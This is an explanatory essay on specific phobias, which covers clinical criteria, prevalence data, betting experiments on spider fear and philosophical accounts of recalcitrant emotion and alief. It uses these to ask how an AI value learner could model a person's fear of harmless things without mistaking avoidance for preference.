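# Phobic fear as a welfare cost when the danger is imaginary

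## What a phobia consists of and why it is hard to read as a preference

A specific phobia is a lasting, intense fear of an object or situation, out of proportion to the danger it poses. Common objects include dogs, spiders, heights, needles and aeroplanes. The fear usually begins in childhood, and people who have it often arrange parts of their lives to avoid what they fear. Clinicians treat phobias as disorders. Phobias also raise the question of how much suffering should count when the danger behind it does not exist, which matters to anyone who has to judge how well another person's life is going, such as an economist, a court or the designer of an AI system.

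Suppose a woman, Ruth, is walking to work along a quiet street when she sees a neighbour fifty metres away, coming towards her with a terrier on a lead. The dog is small and old, and has never bitten anyone. Ruth crosses between moving cars to the other pavement, and crosses back once the dog has passed.

Something in Ruth represented the dog as dangerous. This is the threat appraisal, and it can be present even if she would not say that the dog is dangerous. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) summarises the family of theories that the term comes from. According to these theories, an emotion results from how a person evaluates a situation, so events with nothing physical in common can produce the same feeling if the person evaluates them alike. Ruth also felt dreadful for about a minute. The hedonic cost is how bad the fear feels while it lasts. Finally, she crossed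 the road, which is avoidance.

Ruth's appraisal of the terrier as dangerous was mistaken, because the terrier is harmless. But the unpleasantness of her fear is not a judgment that could be mistaken, and her minute of fear was as unpleasant as a minute of fear about a dog that bites.

A neighbour at a window sees only that Ruth crosses the street, and a phone that logs her position records nothing more. A man going to the bakery opposite would cross in the same way, and so would someone who finds dogs smelly, or a postman who knows that this particular dog bites. An observer standing close might notice that Ruth had gone pale, and could ask her why she crossed. But the better she is at avoiding dogs, the less distress there may be to notice, because she crosses early enough to escape the worst of the fear.

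### How clinicians define it

Psychiatrists in the United States and many other countries diagnose by the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Specific Phobia Comparison* (2016), by the US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, sets the criteria of the fourth edition beside those of the fifth. In paraphrase, DSM-5 asks for all of the following:

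- The person has marked fear or anxiety about a specific object or situation.
- The object or situation almost always provokes that fear at once.
- The person actively avoids it, or else endures it with intense fear or anxiety.
- The fear is out of proportion to the real danger, and to what is normal in the person's social and cultural setting.
- The fear, anxiety or avoidance persists, typically for six months or more.
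- It causes clinically significant distress, or impairs the person's social life, work or some other important area.
- No other mental disorder explains it better. (Someone who avoids dogs because they bring back a traumatic attack may have post-traumatic stress disorder instead.)

DSM-IV required the patient to recognise that the fear was excessive or unreasonable, rather than requiring a comparison with the real danger. Read strictly, this excluded anyone so sure that terriers are deadly that their fear seemed sensible to them. DSM-5 dropped the requirement, so the person making the diagnosis now compares the fear with the danger. Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, traces the change to clinicians who had noted that some patients seemed convinced their fears were reasonable. Elsey adds that such patients appear to be a small minority.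 However, experiments on spider fear show that what the majority believe about the danger is less simple than that suggests.

The new wording compares the person's fear, not their belief, with the danger. Ruth can therefore meet the criteria whether she thinks the terrier will bite her or knows that it won't. A diagnosis is no evidence that a patient holds a false belief, and an AI system that found "specific phobia" in Ruth's medical record could not infer from it whether she expects to be bitten.

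Avoidance is also optional. Someone who walks past the terrier every morning, rigid with fear, meets the third criterion just as Ruth does, but the neighbour's evidence would suggest that they have no problem with dogs.

The editions also differ in which distress they count toward a diagnosis. DSM-IV counted interference with normal life or marked distress *about having the phobia*, while DSM-5 counts distress caused by the fear, anxiety or avoidance. Under DSM-5, a person who has never minded being phobic can still qualify if the fear itself is distressing enough.

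Under the criteria in the eleventh edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which BMJ Best Practice reproduces, the fear must also be marked and excessive, and it may come on when the person only anticipates the object. Ruth may dread Monday's walk on Sunday evening. That dread belongs in the hedonic cost, even if the neighbour and the dog are away on Monday.

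### How common phobias are, and what they do to people's lives

The largest body of evidence comes from the World Mental Health Surveys, a World Health Organization project that interviewed nationally representative samples. *The cross-national epidemiology of specific phobia in the World Mental Health Surveys* (Wardenaar, Lim and colleagues, 2017) pooled 25 of these surveys from 22 countries, with 124,902 respondents interviewed between 2001 and 2011. Of these respondents, 7.4% had had a specific phobia at some point in their lives and 5.5% had had one in the past twelve months. The twelve-month rate was 7.7% among women and 3.3% among men. Half of those affected had developed the phobia by the age of eight. *Frequency of and sex distribution in specific phobia subtypes* summarizes the same survey and reports that animals were the most common object (3.8%), ahead of blood, injections and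 injury (3.0%) and high places (2.8%).

Roughly three quarters of the people who had ever had a phobia still had it in the year before the interview (the twelve-month figure divided by the lifetime figure), so the fear is seldom brief. The interviews used DSM-IV, which requires patients to see their fear as excessive, and may therefore have missed some people whom DSM-5 would include. If Elsey is right that few patients lack this insight, the number missed should be small.

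Of people who had a phobia in the past year, 18.7% reported severe role impairment, meaning serious trouble with ordinary roles such as work, running a home or seeing other people. A later analysis of the surveys, *Childhood generalized specific phobia as an early marker of internalizing psychopathology*, found 19.1%. Among people whose phobias began early in life, the share with severe impairment rose with the number of types of fear, from 17.5% for those with one type to 26.5% for those with four or more.

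The figure of one sufferer in five counts only severe cases, so it understates how many people phobias trouble. It also measures how much a phobia interferes with what people do, not how bad the fear feels, and the two can move in opposite directions. Someone who lives on the twentieth floor and fears lifts has to choose every day between the fear and the stairs. A city dweller who fears snakes may lose almost nothing by avoiding them, but could still suffer badly on the one afternoon when a friend brings out a pet python.

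Behaviour is also a poor guide to the burden because people may go without treatment even when a phobia bothers them a lot. Wardenaar and colleagues found that only 23.1% of people with a phobia in the past year reported any treatment for it. The rate ranged from 9.6% to 30.1% across groups of countries by income, which suggests that whether people get treatment depends in good part on what is available and what they can afford.

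### What a machine could infer from the crossing

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants, or what is good for them, and acts on the result. Suppose Ruth's phone runs one that plans her walking routes and has a year of her movements to learn from.

To get from movements to wants, the system needs a model of Ruth as someone who chooses. Such a model usually has two parts. The reward function says how good each outcome is for her. The world model holds her beliefs about what is the case and what her actions will lead to. Together they yield a choice. For each action open to her, take every outcome that might follow, multiply its probability by its reward, and add up the results:

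expected reward of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (reward of the outcome)

The modelled Ruth then takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities come from her world model and the rewards from her reward function.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the rewards and a program learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. Sotala lists it among the proposed approaches to value learning and credits it to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

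The simplest form of the method assumes that the person's world model is accurate. The terrier doesn't bite, so Ruth is assumed to know that, and only her reward function can explain why she walked into traffic. The system therefore infers that she values distance from dogs very highly. If the designer allows her world model to be wrong, a second explanation fits just as well: Ruth minds a bite about as much as anybody does, but greatly overestimates the chance of one. The designer cannot tell from the crossing alone which explanation is right, because a high probability of something moderately bad and a low probability of something terrible can have the same expected value.

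Neither explanation includes fear. The outcomes in the sum are bites, lost minutes and metres of distance from a dog. A minute of terror beside a dog that does nothing is also an outcome, and quite possibly the one Ruth crosses the road to escape, but it is in the sum only if the designer includes it.

Sotala makes a similar but more general complaint about the standard concept of a preference. In economics and decision theory, a preference is in effect a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a choice between options. This is very useful to economists because they can model behaviour without knowing the reasons behind it, but it leaves out what the person experiences. One of Sotala's examples is a children's game called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the *other* one. Three-year-olds often point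 at the tray with five treats and so get only two, even though they understand the rule. A system that inferred preferences only from these choices would record a preference for fewer treats.

Avoidance also spreads, which makes it even harder to interpret. Sotala borrows an example from a book on therapy, in which a person with a fear of snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any situation where someone might suggest a zoo, and then about situations that could lead to those. Sotala compares this to a reinforcement learning program, which passes the value of one state back to the states that come before it. If Ruth's fear spread in the same way, her phone would record her avoiding the park, later the friend who likes to meet there, and perhaps eventually that friend's calls. By then the data might contain no sign of dogs, and an observer would think Ruth had stopped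 liking her friend.

### Two opposite mistakes

Ruth's value learner can go wrong by copying her avoidance. It records that she stays away from dogs and classes this as a preference, like her liking for quiet streets. It then adds twenty minutes to her walk and steers her away from a flat she would love because the building allows pets. It never suggests treatment, because a preference doesn't need treating. If Ruth crosses the street because she expects a bite, the system has treated a false belief as a desire. The policy does spare her some minutes of fear, but only by accident. Because the system doesn't represent those minutes as what matters, it can't look for a less burdensome way to prevent them.

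The system can also go wrong by discarding Ruth's avoidance as an error, on the grounds that she crosses the road only because she thinks the dog is dangerous and would stay on her own side if she knew it wasn't. It therefore sends her down the short route past the terrier, perhaps with a reassuring message about how rarely small dogs hurt anyone. Ruth agrees with every word of the message and is terrified all the same. Elsey points out that truly fearful patients rarely take comfort from knowing the statistics on plane crashes or recognising that a common house spider is not dangerous. The system correctly discounts the bite, but it also leaves out the minute of fear Ruth feels as she passes the dog.

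The harm done by the second mistake depends on how much of the fear remains once the person knows the truth. If telling Ruth the truth about terriers calmed her, deletion would do no harm, but the truth mostly doesn't calm people with phobias. Which mistake is worse in a given case also depends on how much harm the avoidance does, and missing a blood test can do much more harm than taking a detour.

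A better accounting would count the fear as a cost but not the imagined bite. This is easy in Ruth's case, because we are told that the danger is imaginary and the fear is real. It is much harder for someone who can see only the route she takes. Even a system that knew both facts would still have to decide what to do about the fear: plan around it, help her lose it, or leave the matter to her. The following cases test approaches between copying a fearful preference unchanged and deleting it, starting with what frightened people say will happen when they meet a spider and what they will bet on.

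## What people with spider fear predict and what they bet on

Researchers can study whether frightened people expect to be hurt by asking them or by paying them for accurate predictions. Payment gives people a reason to report the number they think is correct, whereas on a questionnaire they lose nothing by giving one that merely feels right. Elsey used both methods on the same people in three Amsterdam experiments, reported in a thesis chapter called "Reality Cheque".

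### Predictions with and without a prize

The first experiment covered fears of spiders, heights and needles in 145 psychology students. Students who said they had an above-average fear of one of these, and who scored high on a questionnaire about it, answered questions about that fear. Students with low scores served as a comparison group.

In the belief task, students in the spider group imagined a confrontation with a house spider six or seven centimetres across. They rated how likely each of six outcomes was to happen to them, from 0 (certain not to happen) to 100 (certain to happen). In the betting task, they read that a university clinic would soon expose 50 phobic patients to much the same situation, and they predicted how many of the patients would experience each outcome. The student with the most accurate predictions would win €50. Elsey doubled these answers to put them on the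 same 0–100 scale. (The study of 50 patients never took place, and the researchers picked the winner by lottery.)

The median answers about spiders were as follows.

| Outcome | Belief about oneself: fearful | Belief about oneself: unafraid | Bet about patients: fearful | Bet about patients: unafraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spider jumps on the person | 40.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The spider bites | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
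| The person can't get the spider off | 32 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The person has a heart attack | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The person faints | 4 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| It feels "absolutely terrible" | 70.5 | 0 | 87 | 93 |

The fearful students put the chance of the spider jumping on them at 40.5, but with money at stake they expected it to jump on only 6 patients in 100, close to the 2 in 100 that the unafraid students predicted. Their prediction of distress did not fall in the same way. They expected 87 patients in 100 to be so scared that it felt absolutely terrible, and the unafraid students expected 93.

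When the students were paid for accuracy, they stopped predicting most of the danger but still predicted the distress. This matters for a system like the one on Ruth's phone, which has to decide what to keep when it corrects her mistake about the terrier. If fearful people drop their predictions of danger when paid to be accurate, a system can ignore that danger without overruling them, but it would overrule them if it also ignored the distress, which even people with no fear of spiders expect a phobic patient to feel.

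However, the students were offered a prize only in the second task, when they made predictions about patients instead of themselves. A student might have thought that spiders were more likely to jump on her than on other people. The rise in predicted distress from 70.5 to 87 may only mean that the students thought the patients were more frightened than they themselves were. Since the students knew the patients had phobias, they were always likely to predict that most would feel terrible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the danger than about the distress.

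The needle group showed a similar pattern. Fearful students put the chance of physical harm from an injection or blood test at 40 for themselves and 2 for patients, and unafraid students also predicted 2 for patients. The fearful students' estimates of the chance of feeling terrible differed much less, at 80 for themselves and 74 for patients.

The results for heights fit the pattern less well. Fearful students rated the chance of a ladder breaking at 16 for themselves and 4 for patients, but the unafraid students said 0 for patients, and the gap between the groups remained statistically significant. The fearful students' predictions that the person would freeze on the ladder and need rescuing rose from 30 for themselves to 48 for patients. This makes sense because fear can cause freezing. It can also cause fainting at the sight of a needle, which the unafraid students expected of 27 patients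 in 100. A system that deleted every danger a phobic person mentions would therefore delete some that fear can cause.

### Betting beside a live spider

In the second and third experiments, participants made predictions about themselves. The second had 49 women, 25 of them highly afraid of spiders, and the third had 48, all highly afraid. The experimenters told each woman that she would soon step barefoot into an enclosure, stand next to a large spider under a transparent cover, and touch it with a brush once the cover came off.

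Each woman rated the chances of five events, such as the spider running onto her bare feet. An onlooker could check whether each event happened, and neither she nor the experimenter could control it. She also rated how tense, anxious and scared she felt. She then took the event she had rated most likely and split €100 between betting that it would happen and betting that it wouldn't. If she bet €75 that the spider would jump on her and €25 that it wouldn't, she could win €75 if it jumped and €25 if it didn't. One woman in each experiment, chosen at random, would receive her winnings.

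Some of the women did all this while the spider was in another room, and others while standing beside it. In the second experiment every woman did both, first far and then near. Elsey suspected that a woman who noticed a mismatch between her ratings and her bet might adjust her answers the second time. In the third experiment, therefore, 23 women answered only from far away and 25 only next to the spider. In the end, nobody had to touch the spider. The experimenters let the women out and showed them a video of someone else doing the task, in which the spider ran away.

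Elsey pooled the data from both experiments. Fearful women felt much worse than unafraid women and gave much higher ratings of danger, wherever the spider was. The two groups differed much less in their bets. When the spider was in another room, fearful women bet a little more on the feared event, and the range of plausible differences only just excluded zero. When the women were beside the spider, the range included zero in both experiments.

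The bets should have differed most between fearful women who went straight to the spider, standing barefoot beside it, and unafraid women who were in a different room. The fearful women felt far more afraid and said the feared event was far more likely. But the two groups' bets differed only slightly, and the data were compatible with no difference.

Elsey also checked which answers were correlated, using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of participants. Tau is 1 if the woman in each pair who scores higher on one measure also scores higher on the other, and 0 if the two measures are unrelated.

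| Group | Belief and fear | Belief and bet | Fear and bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful, far from the spider | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fearful, next to the spider | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Unafraid, far from the spider | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Unafraid, next to the spider | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.04 |

Among unafraid women in a different room from the spider, the stated probability predicted the bet fairly well. Among fearful women, it predicted how frightened they felt better than it predicted the bet. For fearful women next to the spider, the data were about 14,000 times as likely if belief and fear are related as if they are unrelated. For belief and bet, the ratio was only 1.14, which is hardly evidence either way, so the experiments don't show that fearful women's beliefs and bets are unrelated. Fearful women's bets also varied less than unafraid women's, which by itself makes a correlation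 harder to detect.

Elsey suggests that the number a fearful woman first gives is an emotionally loaded sort of belief, different from what she thinks will happen once she reflects. (The chapter compares it to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic, emotionally loaded response that can conflict with what a person believes.)

If that is right, a value learner can go wrong even when it asks people what they expect. Suppose Ruth's phone asks how likely the terrier is to bite her, and she says 40%. The system treats this as a false belief that fully explains why she crosses the road. But if her answer partly reported how frightened she gets, the system has mistaken a sign of her distress for a forecast. When it corrects the forecast, it discards the only evidence it had of her fear.

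### Whether the bets measure belief

Elsey's argument depends on the assumption that participants earn most by betting in line with what they believe. Under the payment rule in the spider experiments, this isn't quite true. Suppose a woman thinks the spider will jump on her with probability *p*, and she puts *x* of her €100 on its doing so. Her expected winnings in euros are

*p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × (100 − *x*) = 100 × (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *x*

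If *p* is below one half, 2*p* − 1 is negative, so every euro she bets on the jump lowers her expected winnings. She maximizes them by betting nothing on it, whether she thinks the chance is 40% or 6%. A fearful woman and an unafraid woman who truly disagreed by that much could therefore place identical bets.

The participants probably didn't reason this way. If they had, the unafraid women's bets would not have risen so steadily with their stated beliefs. People who dislike risk tend to spread their money, putting more on an event the more likely they think it is. Still, the rule could have made the two groups' bets look more alike than their beliefs were.

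A later paper from the same group, *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears*, avoids this problem. It reports five online experiments with 560 participants in total. In four, people afraid of spiders, needles or snakes rated how likely events were if they encountered what they feared. A random half were first told to imagine having to bet on each event. Both halves used the same 0–100 scale and no money changed hands, so the payment rule could not have affected the answers. Those who imagined a bet gave lower ratings for dangers such as a bite, though the snake result was less certain because fewer people took part.

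Gangadien, Schrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Cheque*, addressed two other doubts. The first was that fearful people might gamble differently from others, so the researchers added a bet on a neutral matter, and the two groups used similar strategies. The second was that participants might have kept their bets close to the probability they had just stated, in order to look consistent. In an experiment with 75 participants, the researchers prevented people from anchoring their bets to an earlier rating, and the difference between fearful and unafraid people's bets disappeared. The small difference that remained in Elsey's data may therefore have come from people keeping their bets close to their stated probabilities.

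That paper is the published version of Elsey's chapter, which the thesis lists as in preparation. Its other two experiments had 49 and 47 participants and appear to be the spider experiments from the thesis. The paper does not include the questionnaire experiment with 145 students, so the thesis is the only source for the jumping spider medians.

### Predictions of one's own distress

Participants in Elsey's spider experiments answered questions only about what the spider would do, so the results can't show whether fearful people stand by their predictions about their own feelings. The online experiments can test this because participants rated the likelihood of events, half of which were feelings, such as being "so scared that it just feels absolutely terrible".

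Imagining a bet had little effect on these ratings for feelings. In the two spider experiments, the odds were about two to one that a randomly chosen person who hadn't imagined a bet rated a danger higher than a randomly chosen person who had. For a feeling, the odds were close to even. These people were predicting their own distress, which removes the main weakness of Elsey's first experiment.

Participants also chose which would be worse, the danger or how the encounter would make them feel. In the two spider experiments, 95% and 89% chose the feeling, as did 82% of those afraid of needles and 75% of those afraid of snakes. These choices don't show how much worse the feeling would be, and the participants were American volunteers whose fear was self-reported, not diagnosed. But the majorities are large, and *What's the Risk?*, a questionnaire study, found a similar pattern. People with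 a high fear of spiders estimated a higher risk of becoming anxious at a spider than of the dangers they were asked about. People with little fear of spiders gave anxiety the lowest risk estimates of all.

People with phobias often expect more fear than they end up feeling. They are still right that they will be afraid, whereas a bite they predict from a harmless spider usually doesn't happen at all.

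People with spider fear will also give up rewards to avoid pictures of spiders, which they can find unpleasant without believing that the pictures could hurt them. In *The cost of fear*, 51 people with spider fear and 49 without played a gambling game. In one version, the most rewarding choices came with pictures of spiders. The fearful players tended to avoid the pictures even when doing so reduced their rewards.

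### Patients who say the danger is real

Many psychologists would disagree that the danger can be set aside so easily. In cognitive-behavioural theories of phobia, mistaken beliefs about danger cause the fear, and therapists try to reduce it by correcting those beliefs. Much evidence shows that people with phobias do report such beliefs.

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Cognitive processes in specific phobias and their treatment*, Thorpe (1994) gave people with phobias questionnaires about what would happen if they met the thing they feared. They strongly believed that it would harm them physically or make them behave foolishly, and that they would be unable to cope. Elsey cites a 1993 study by Arntz and colleagues in which patients endorsed a much stranger idea, that a spider might hide and come back ten times as large.

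Menzies and Clarke (1995), in *Danger expectancies and insight in acrophobia*, asked 59 patients with a phobia of heights, and a matched group without one, to rate the danger before and while climbing a ladder. Before the climb, the patients thought a fall more likely than the comparison group did and expected worse injuries from one. They also thought their own anxiety more reasonable. On the ladder, the patients' estimates of danger rose, while the comparison group's did not.

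*Danger expectancies, self-efficacy and insight in spider phobia* (Jones and Menzies, 2000) describes a similar test of 15 people with a spider phobia and a matched group. The phobic participants gave higher estimates of the chance of a bite than the matched group did, even when they were away from the spider. This counts against the view that people with phobias judge danger sensibly until they face the thing they fear. Jones and Menzies concluded that the phobic participants had relatively little insight into how irrational their fears were.

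Flying is another example, and its true odds are well known. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* (Mavromoustakos, Clark and Rock, 2016) examined whether people with flying phobia overestimate the chance of bad outcomes. According to Elsey, some of those surveyed agreed, while safely on the ground, that their plane would probably crash five minutes after take-off.

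These findings are consistent with the Amsterdam data, where Elsey's fearful participants also gave high estimates of danger, both near the spider and far from it, until they had to bet. The disagreement is about what the estimates mean, and the earlier studies can't settle that alone because their participants had nothing to gain from being accurate.

Changes in belief after treatment don't show whether the beliefs cause the fear. Thorpe found that people with spider phobia changed their negative beliefs about spiders more after a single session of treatment than untreated people did, and took this as a sign that the meaning of the spider drives the fear. But if the probability people state partly reflects how afraid they are, it would also fall when their fear fell for some other reason.

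The patient studies have the clear advantage that their participants had phobias. Elsey's participants were students who had not had a diagnostic interview, although their questionnaire scores were in the range that earlier studies found among phobic patients. People with severe phobias might bet money on being bitten. Menzies and Clarke's patients, who feared heights and thought their anxiety was reasonable, seem the most likely to bet on the harm they feared. But with heights it is hard to know how much of the extra danger is imaginary, because a person shaking with fear on a ladder may really be more likely to fall.

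A bet on what a spider will do also doesn't test whether someone overestimates their chances of meeting one. Aue and Hoeppli (2012), in *Encounter expectancy bias in fear of spiders*, gave participants information from which they could work out how likely they were to encounter a spider, a snake or a bird. Participants with spider fear overestimated their chances of meeting a spider compared with the other animals, but those without it did not. Similarly, Ruth might know that the terrier won't bite and still expect to meet dogs more often than she does. Correcting that expectation could help her, because each dog she wrongly expects causes her some dread.

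Averages also hide the people who believe their own fearful predictions. Elsey notes that some fearful participants went on backing the feared event even when they could make money by betting against it, and suggests that therapists could use a real or imagined bet to find out whether a patient believes the prediction. Learning how few sharks there are may help someone who would bet on meeting one at a European beach, but someone who wouldn't take that bet and is still terrified of the water already knows this, and may need direct experience of the sea instead. Ruth's phone could ask her the same sort of question. If she wouldn't bet a euro on the terrier biting her, she already expects not to be bitten, so telling her how rarely small dogs bite won't correct a mistaken belief, and the system has to look for her reason to cross the road in how the dog makes her feel.

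## Fear on a glass walkway known to be safe

The Grand Canyon Skywalk, which opened in March 2007, is a horseshoe-shaped walkway with a glass floor. It extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, over a drop of thousands of feet. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) quotes a newspaper report about a woman who clutched the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and didn't dare move towards the transparent centre.

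Gendler argues that people who step onto the walkway believe it will hold. They would say so if asked, and they would bet on it, much as fearful women in the Amsterdam experiments bet on the spider almost as unafraid women did. They aren't deceiving themselves, because they freely admit that the floor is safe. They haven't forgotten that it's safe either, or they would do something more dramatic than hesitate. Nor are they knowingly taking a risk and hoping for the best, as someone playing Russian roulette does.

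Philosophers call this kind of fear a recalcitrant emotion, meaning one that persists despite a conflicting judgement. The visitor seems to be making a mistake, but it is not obvious what the mistake is, because she correctly believes that the glass is safe.

Some frightened visitors doubt that the glass is safe. Gendler's claim that nobody would willingly step out with even a scintilla of doubt is too strong. A journalist on a press visit wrote in the San Mateo Daily Journal that he had wondered how it would sound if the structure tore loose and fell, and had thought that a gust might push him over the side. He still shuffled to the far end, hunched down and holding the railing. The philosophical puzzle is about visitors who have no such doubts, and an observer can't identify them by their trembling.

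Some of the discomfort may be dizziness rather than fear. Gendler notes that visitors get dizzy because what they see conflicts with their sense of balance and other bodily sensations. A person can feel dizzy without representing anything as dangerous.

### Contradictory beliefs

According to judgement theories, an emotion is, or at least requires, a judgement about how good or bad something is for the person. Robert Solomon, who has defended such a theory since the 1970s under the slogan "emotions are judgments", restates it in *Philosophy and the Emotions* (Hatzimoysis, 2003). If the theory is right, a visitor who fears the walkway judges it dangerous. Since she also judges it safe, she contradicts herself, and her mistake is an ordinary false belief.

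The usual objection is that this makes her far too irrational. As Majeed explains in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, recalcitrant emotions seem to be very common, so the theory implies that people contradict themselves all the time. The theory also doesn't fit how we react to what they say. We would ask a visitor what she meant if she told us that the walkway was dangerous and that it wasn't, but we would understand her at once if she told us that she knew it was safe but was terrified.

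Judgement theorists have several replies. Solomon never meant that the judgements had to be conscious or articulate, so the visitor might hold the false judgement without being able to report it. Martha Nussbaum suggests that people like the visitor switch between the two judgements and never hold both at once. Majeed mentions a third reply, that the visitor might think of the same thing in two ways, for instance as a tested steel structure and as the drop in front of her, and judge it safe under one description and dangerous under the other. This reply works well for someone who doesn't realise that both descriptions fit the same thing, but the visitor does, so it is less clear how it applies to her.

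*Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs* (Pendoley, 2023) challenges the assumption that a belief would have changed in response to the evidence. In some experiments Pendoley cites, people kept relying on information after learning that it was false. But emotions usually respond to what we learn: someone frightened by a noise downstairs normally calms down after finding that it was the cat. If both points hold, a fear that outlasts the evidence might still be a belief.

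That seems logically right, but it is less help with phobias, which Pendoley does not treat in full. To explain why the facts so seldom calm people with phobias, a judgement theorist has to say that the belief behind a person's fear is hard to change, while the belief she states and bets on about the same danger is not.

If the visitor's error is a belief, information should remove it, and the fear should go too. A system advising her could show her the engineer's report. But if Pendoley is right about stubborn beliefs, the report could fail to correct her even though her error is a belief. The system would also need an unusual model of her, because a standard world model gives each outcome a single probability and so can't represent someone who believes both that the glass will hold and that it won't. Averaging the two would give a probability that she doesn't accept in either state of mind.

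### An illusion that she has seen through

Perceptual theories avoid the contradiction by treating fear as a way of perceiving something as dangerous. Tappolet defends a version in which emotions represent the world as being a certain way without using concepts. On this view, the visitor, presumably like a frightened baby, can perceive the drop as dangerous without thinking that it is.

The standard comparison is with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The walkway likewise still seems dangerous to a visitor who knows it is safe. Sabine Döring, whom Pendoley quotes, says that such a person regards only the content of her judgement as true, while the content of her emotion merely appears true to her. Her fear is mistaken in that it misrepresents the floor, but she doesn't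 believe the floor is dangerous.

Bennett Helm and Michael Brady object that this makes her too rational. Nobody criticises a person for still seeing the lines as unequal after measuring them. But if someone stays afraid after judging that she is in little or no danger, we tend to think she should either stop being afraid or change her judgement. Majeed quotes both philosophers presenting a dilemma in which judgement theories attribute too much irrationality to recalcitrant emotions and rival theories attribute too little.

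Brady (2009), in *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions*, argues that such fear is irrational because of what it does to attention. A frightened person keeps looking for signs of danger, whether she wants to or not, and this inclines her to believe she is in danger even though she has already rejected that belief. She would be plainly irrational if she decided that the walkway was dangerous just because of that inclination. Brady thinks that illusions are different because they don't hold our attention against our will, and so don't incline us to believe what we seem to see. This last step is doubtful, because equal lines that look unequal do tempt people to say that they are unequal, which is why people measure them.

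Defenders of the perceptual theory can answer the complaint in at least two ways. Döring denies that recalcitrant emotions are irrational. Others can accept that they are, and say they differ from visual illusions because people do lose their fears, whereas nobody learns to see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal. So it makes some sense to tell a person that she ought to work on her fear of heights, even if she can't do anything about it while standing on the glass.

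In *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, Benbaji (2013) thinks the comparison with illusions is misleading and proposes weakness of will instead. A smoker who lights a cigarette against her better judgement does so for a reason, that she will enjoy it, but she has a better reason not to. The visitor might likewise be responding to something real, such as the depth of the canyon, even though the strength of the glass is a better reason to stay calm. Her error would then be in how much each consideration moves her.

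These philosophers are partly answering different questions. Grzankowski (2023) distinguishes an emotion's ability to persist against a belief from the rational pressure the two put on each other, which the person can relieve by revising one of them. Majeed doubts that our sense of this irrationality is precise enough for choosing between theories, partly because recalcitrant fears aren't all alike. Some might rest on an unconscious judgement of danger. Others might begin in a fast brain pathway before the person has consciously seen what frightened her, and so rest on no judgement.

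Someone modelling the visitor doesn't need to settle the argument about rationality, because whether she deserves criticism for her fear doesn't affect how long it lasts or how bad it feels. The modeller needs to know whether the fear will stop once she has the facts, and if fear is like an illusion, it probably won't.

### Alief

Gendler thinks the visitor is in a kind of mental state that philosophers had not named, which she calls an alief. A typical alief has three parts, which occur together because the person, or her ancestors, learned to associate them. On the Skywalk, they are the look of a cliff edge, the feeling of fear and the muscles getting ready to retreat. Gendler puts the content roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" The sight of the drop sets off all three parts automatically, whatever the visitor believes.

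Unlike a belief, an alief doesn't involve accepting anything as true. Gendler's best evidence for this is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, who poured sugar from the same container into two bottles while the participants watched. The participants then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink anything sweetened from the bottle marked "not poison". It is hard to say they believed, or even imagined, that it contained cyanide, since the label denied it, so the mention of poison was apparently enough to make them reluctant.

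If phobic fear works the same way, reassurance could backfire. A message on Ruth's phone saying that the terrier won't bite also makes her think of biting.

Gendler also considers whether the visitor merely half-believes that she is in danger. The philosopher H. H. Price used half-belief to explain why people step into a busy street to avoid walking under a ladder. He observed that the same people walk under it without a qualm if they are about to miss a train. Gendler replies by imagining a station across a deep chasm, reached by a transparent glass bridge. A person late for her train would still hesitate. If her child were in danger on the other side, she would probably cross, but she would shudder as she did, even though she was as certain of the glass as of any solid floor. This thought experiment rests on Gendler's guess about how people would behave, though it seems a good guess.

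Since evidence revises beliefs but not aliefs, a person can know the walkway is safe and still have the alief. Gendler still finds fault with her, because aliefs that conflict with beliefs violate a norm of coherence between thought and behaviour. Someone who merely imagines falling doesn't violate this norm. This gives Gendler an answer to Helm and Brady, although she mostly names the norm without explaining why people should follow it.

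The main objection, which Gendler raises in a footnote, is that alief may not be one kind of state. The visitor may just be having a thought, feeling an emotion and getting ready to move, all at once. The reply is that we need three words to describe the state only because of the vocabulary we have. Gendler adds that the bundle may come first, and that creatures may build separate beliefs and desires out of it.

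Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For the Skywalk, such an explanation might be that the visitor believes the floor is safe, finds the view of the drop horrible, and wants to get away from it. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain fewer cases than Gendler claims.

The examples of alief are suspiciously varied. Gendler once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She calls this an alief too, but it seems more like a habit, and it involved no suffering. If the term covers both this and reactions to the Skywalk, we learn little about how someone feels from knowing that she has an alief. A modeller would still have to find out whether a person who flinches is also afraid.

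### Putting the visitor into a model

The practical difference between these answers shows up when a system has to plan the visitor's day. Suppose it measures everything in the same units of benefit to her. Let *V* be her enjoyment of the view, *p* the chance that the glass breaks, *L* the loss if it does, and *F* how bad the fear feels while she is out there. Walking out is worth

*V* − *p* × *L* − *F*

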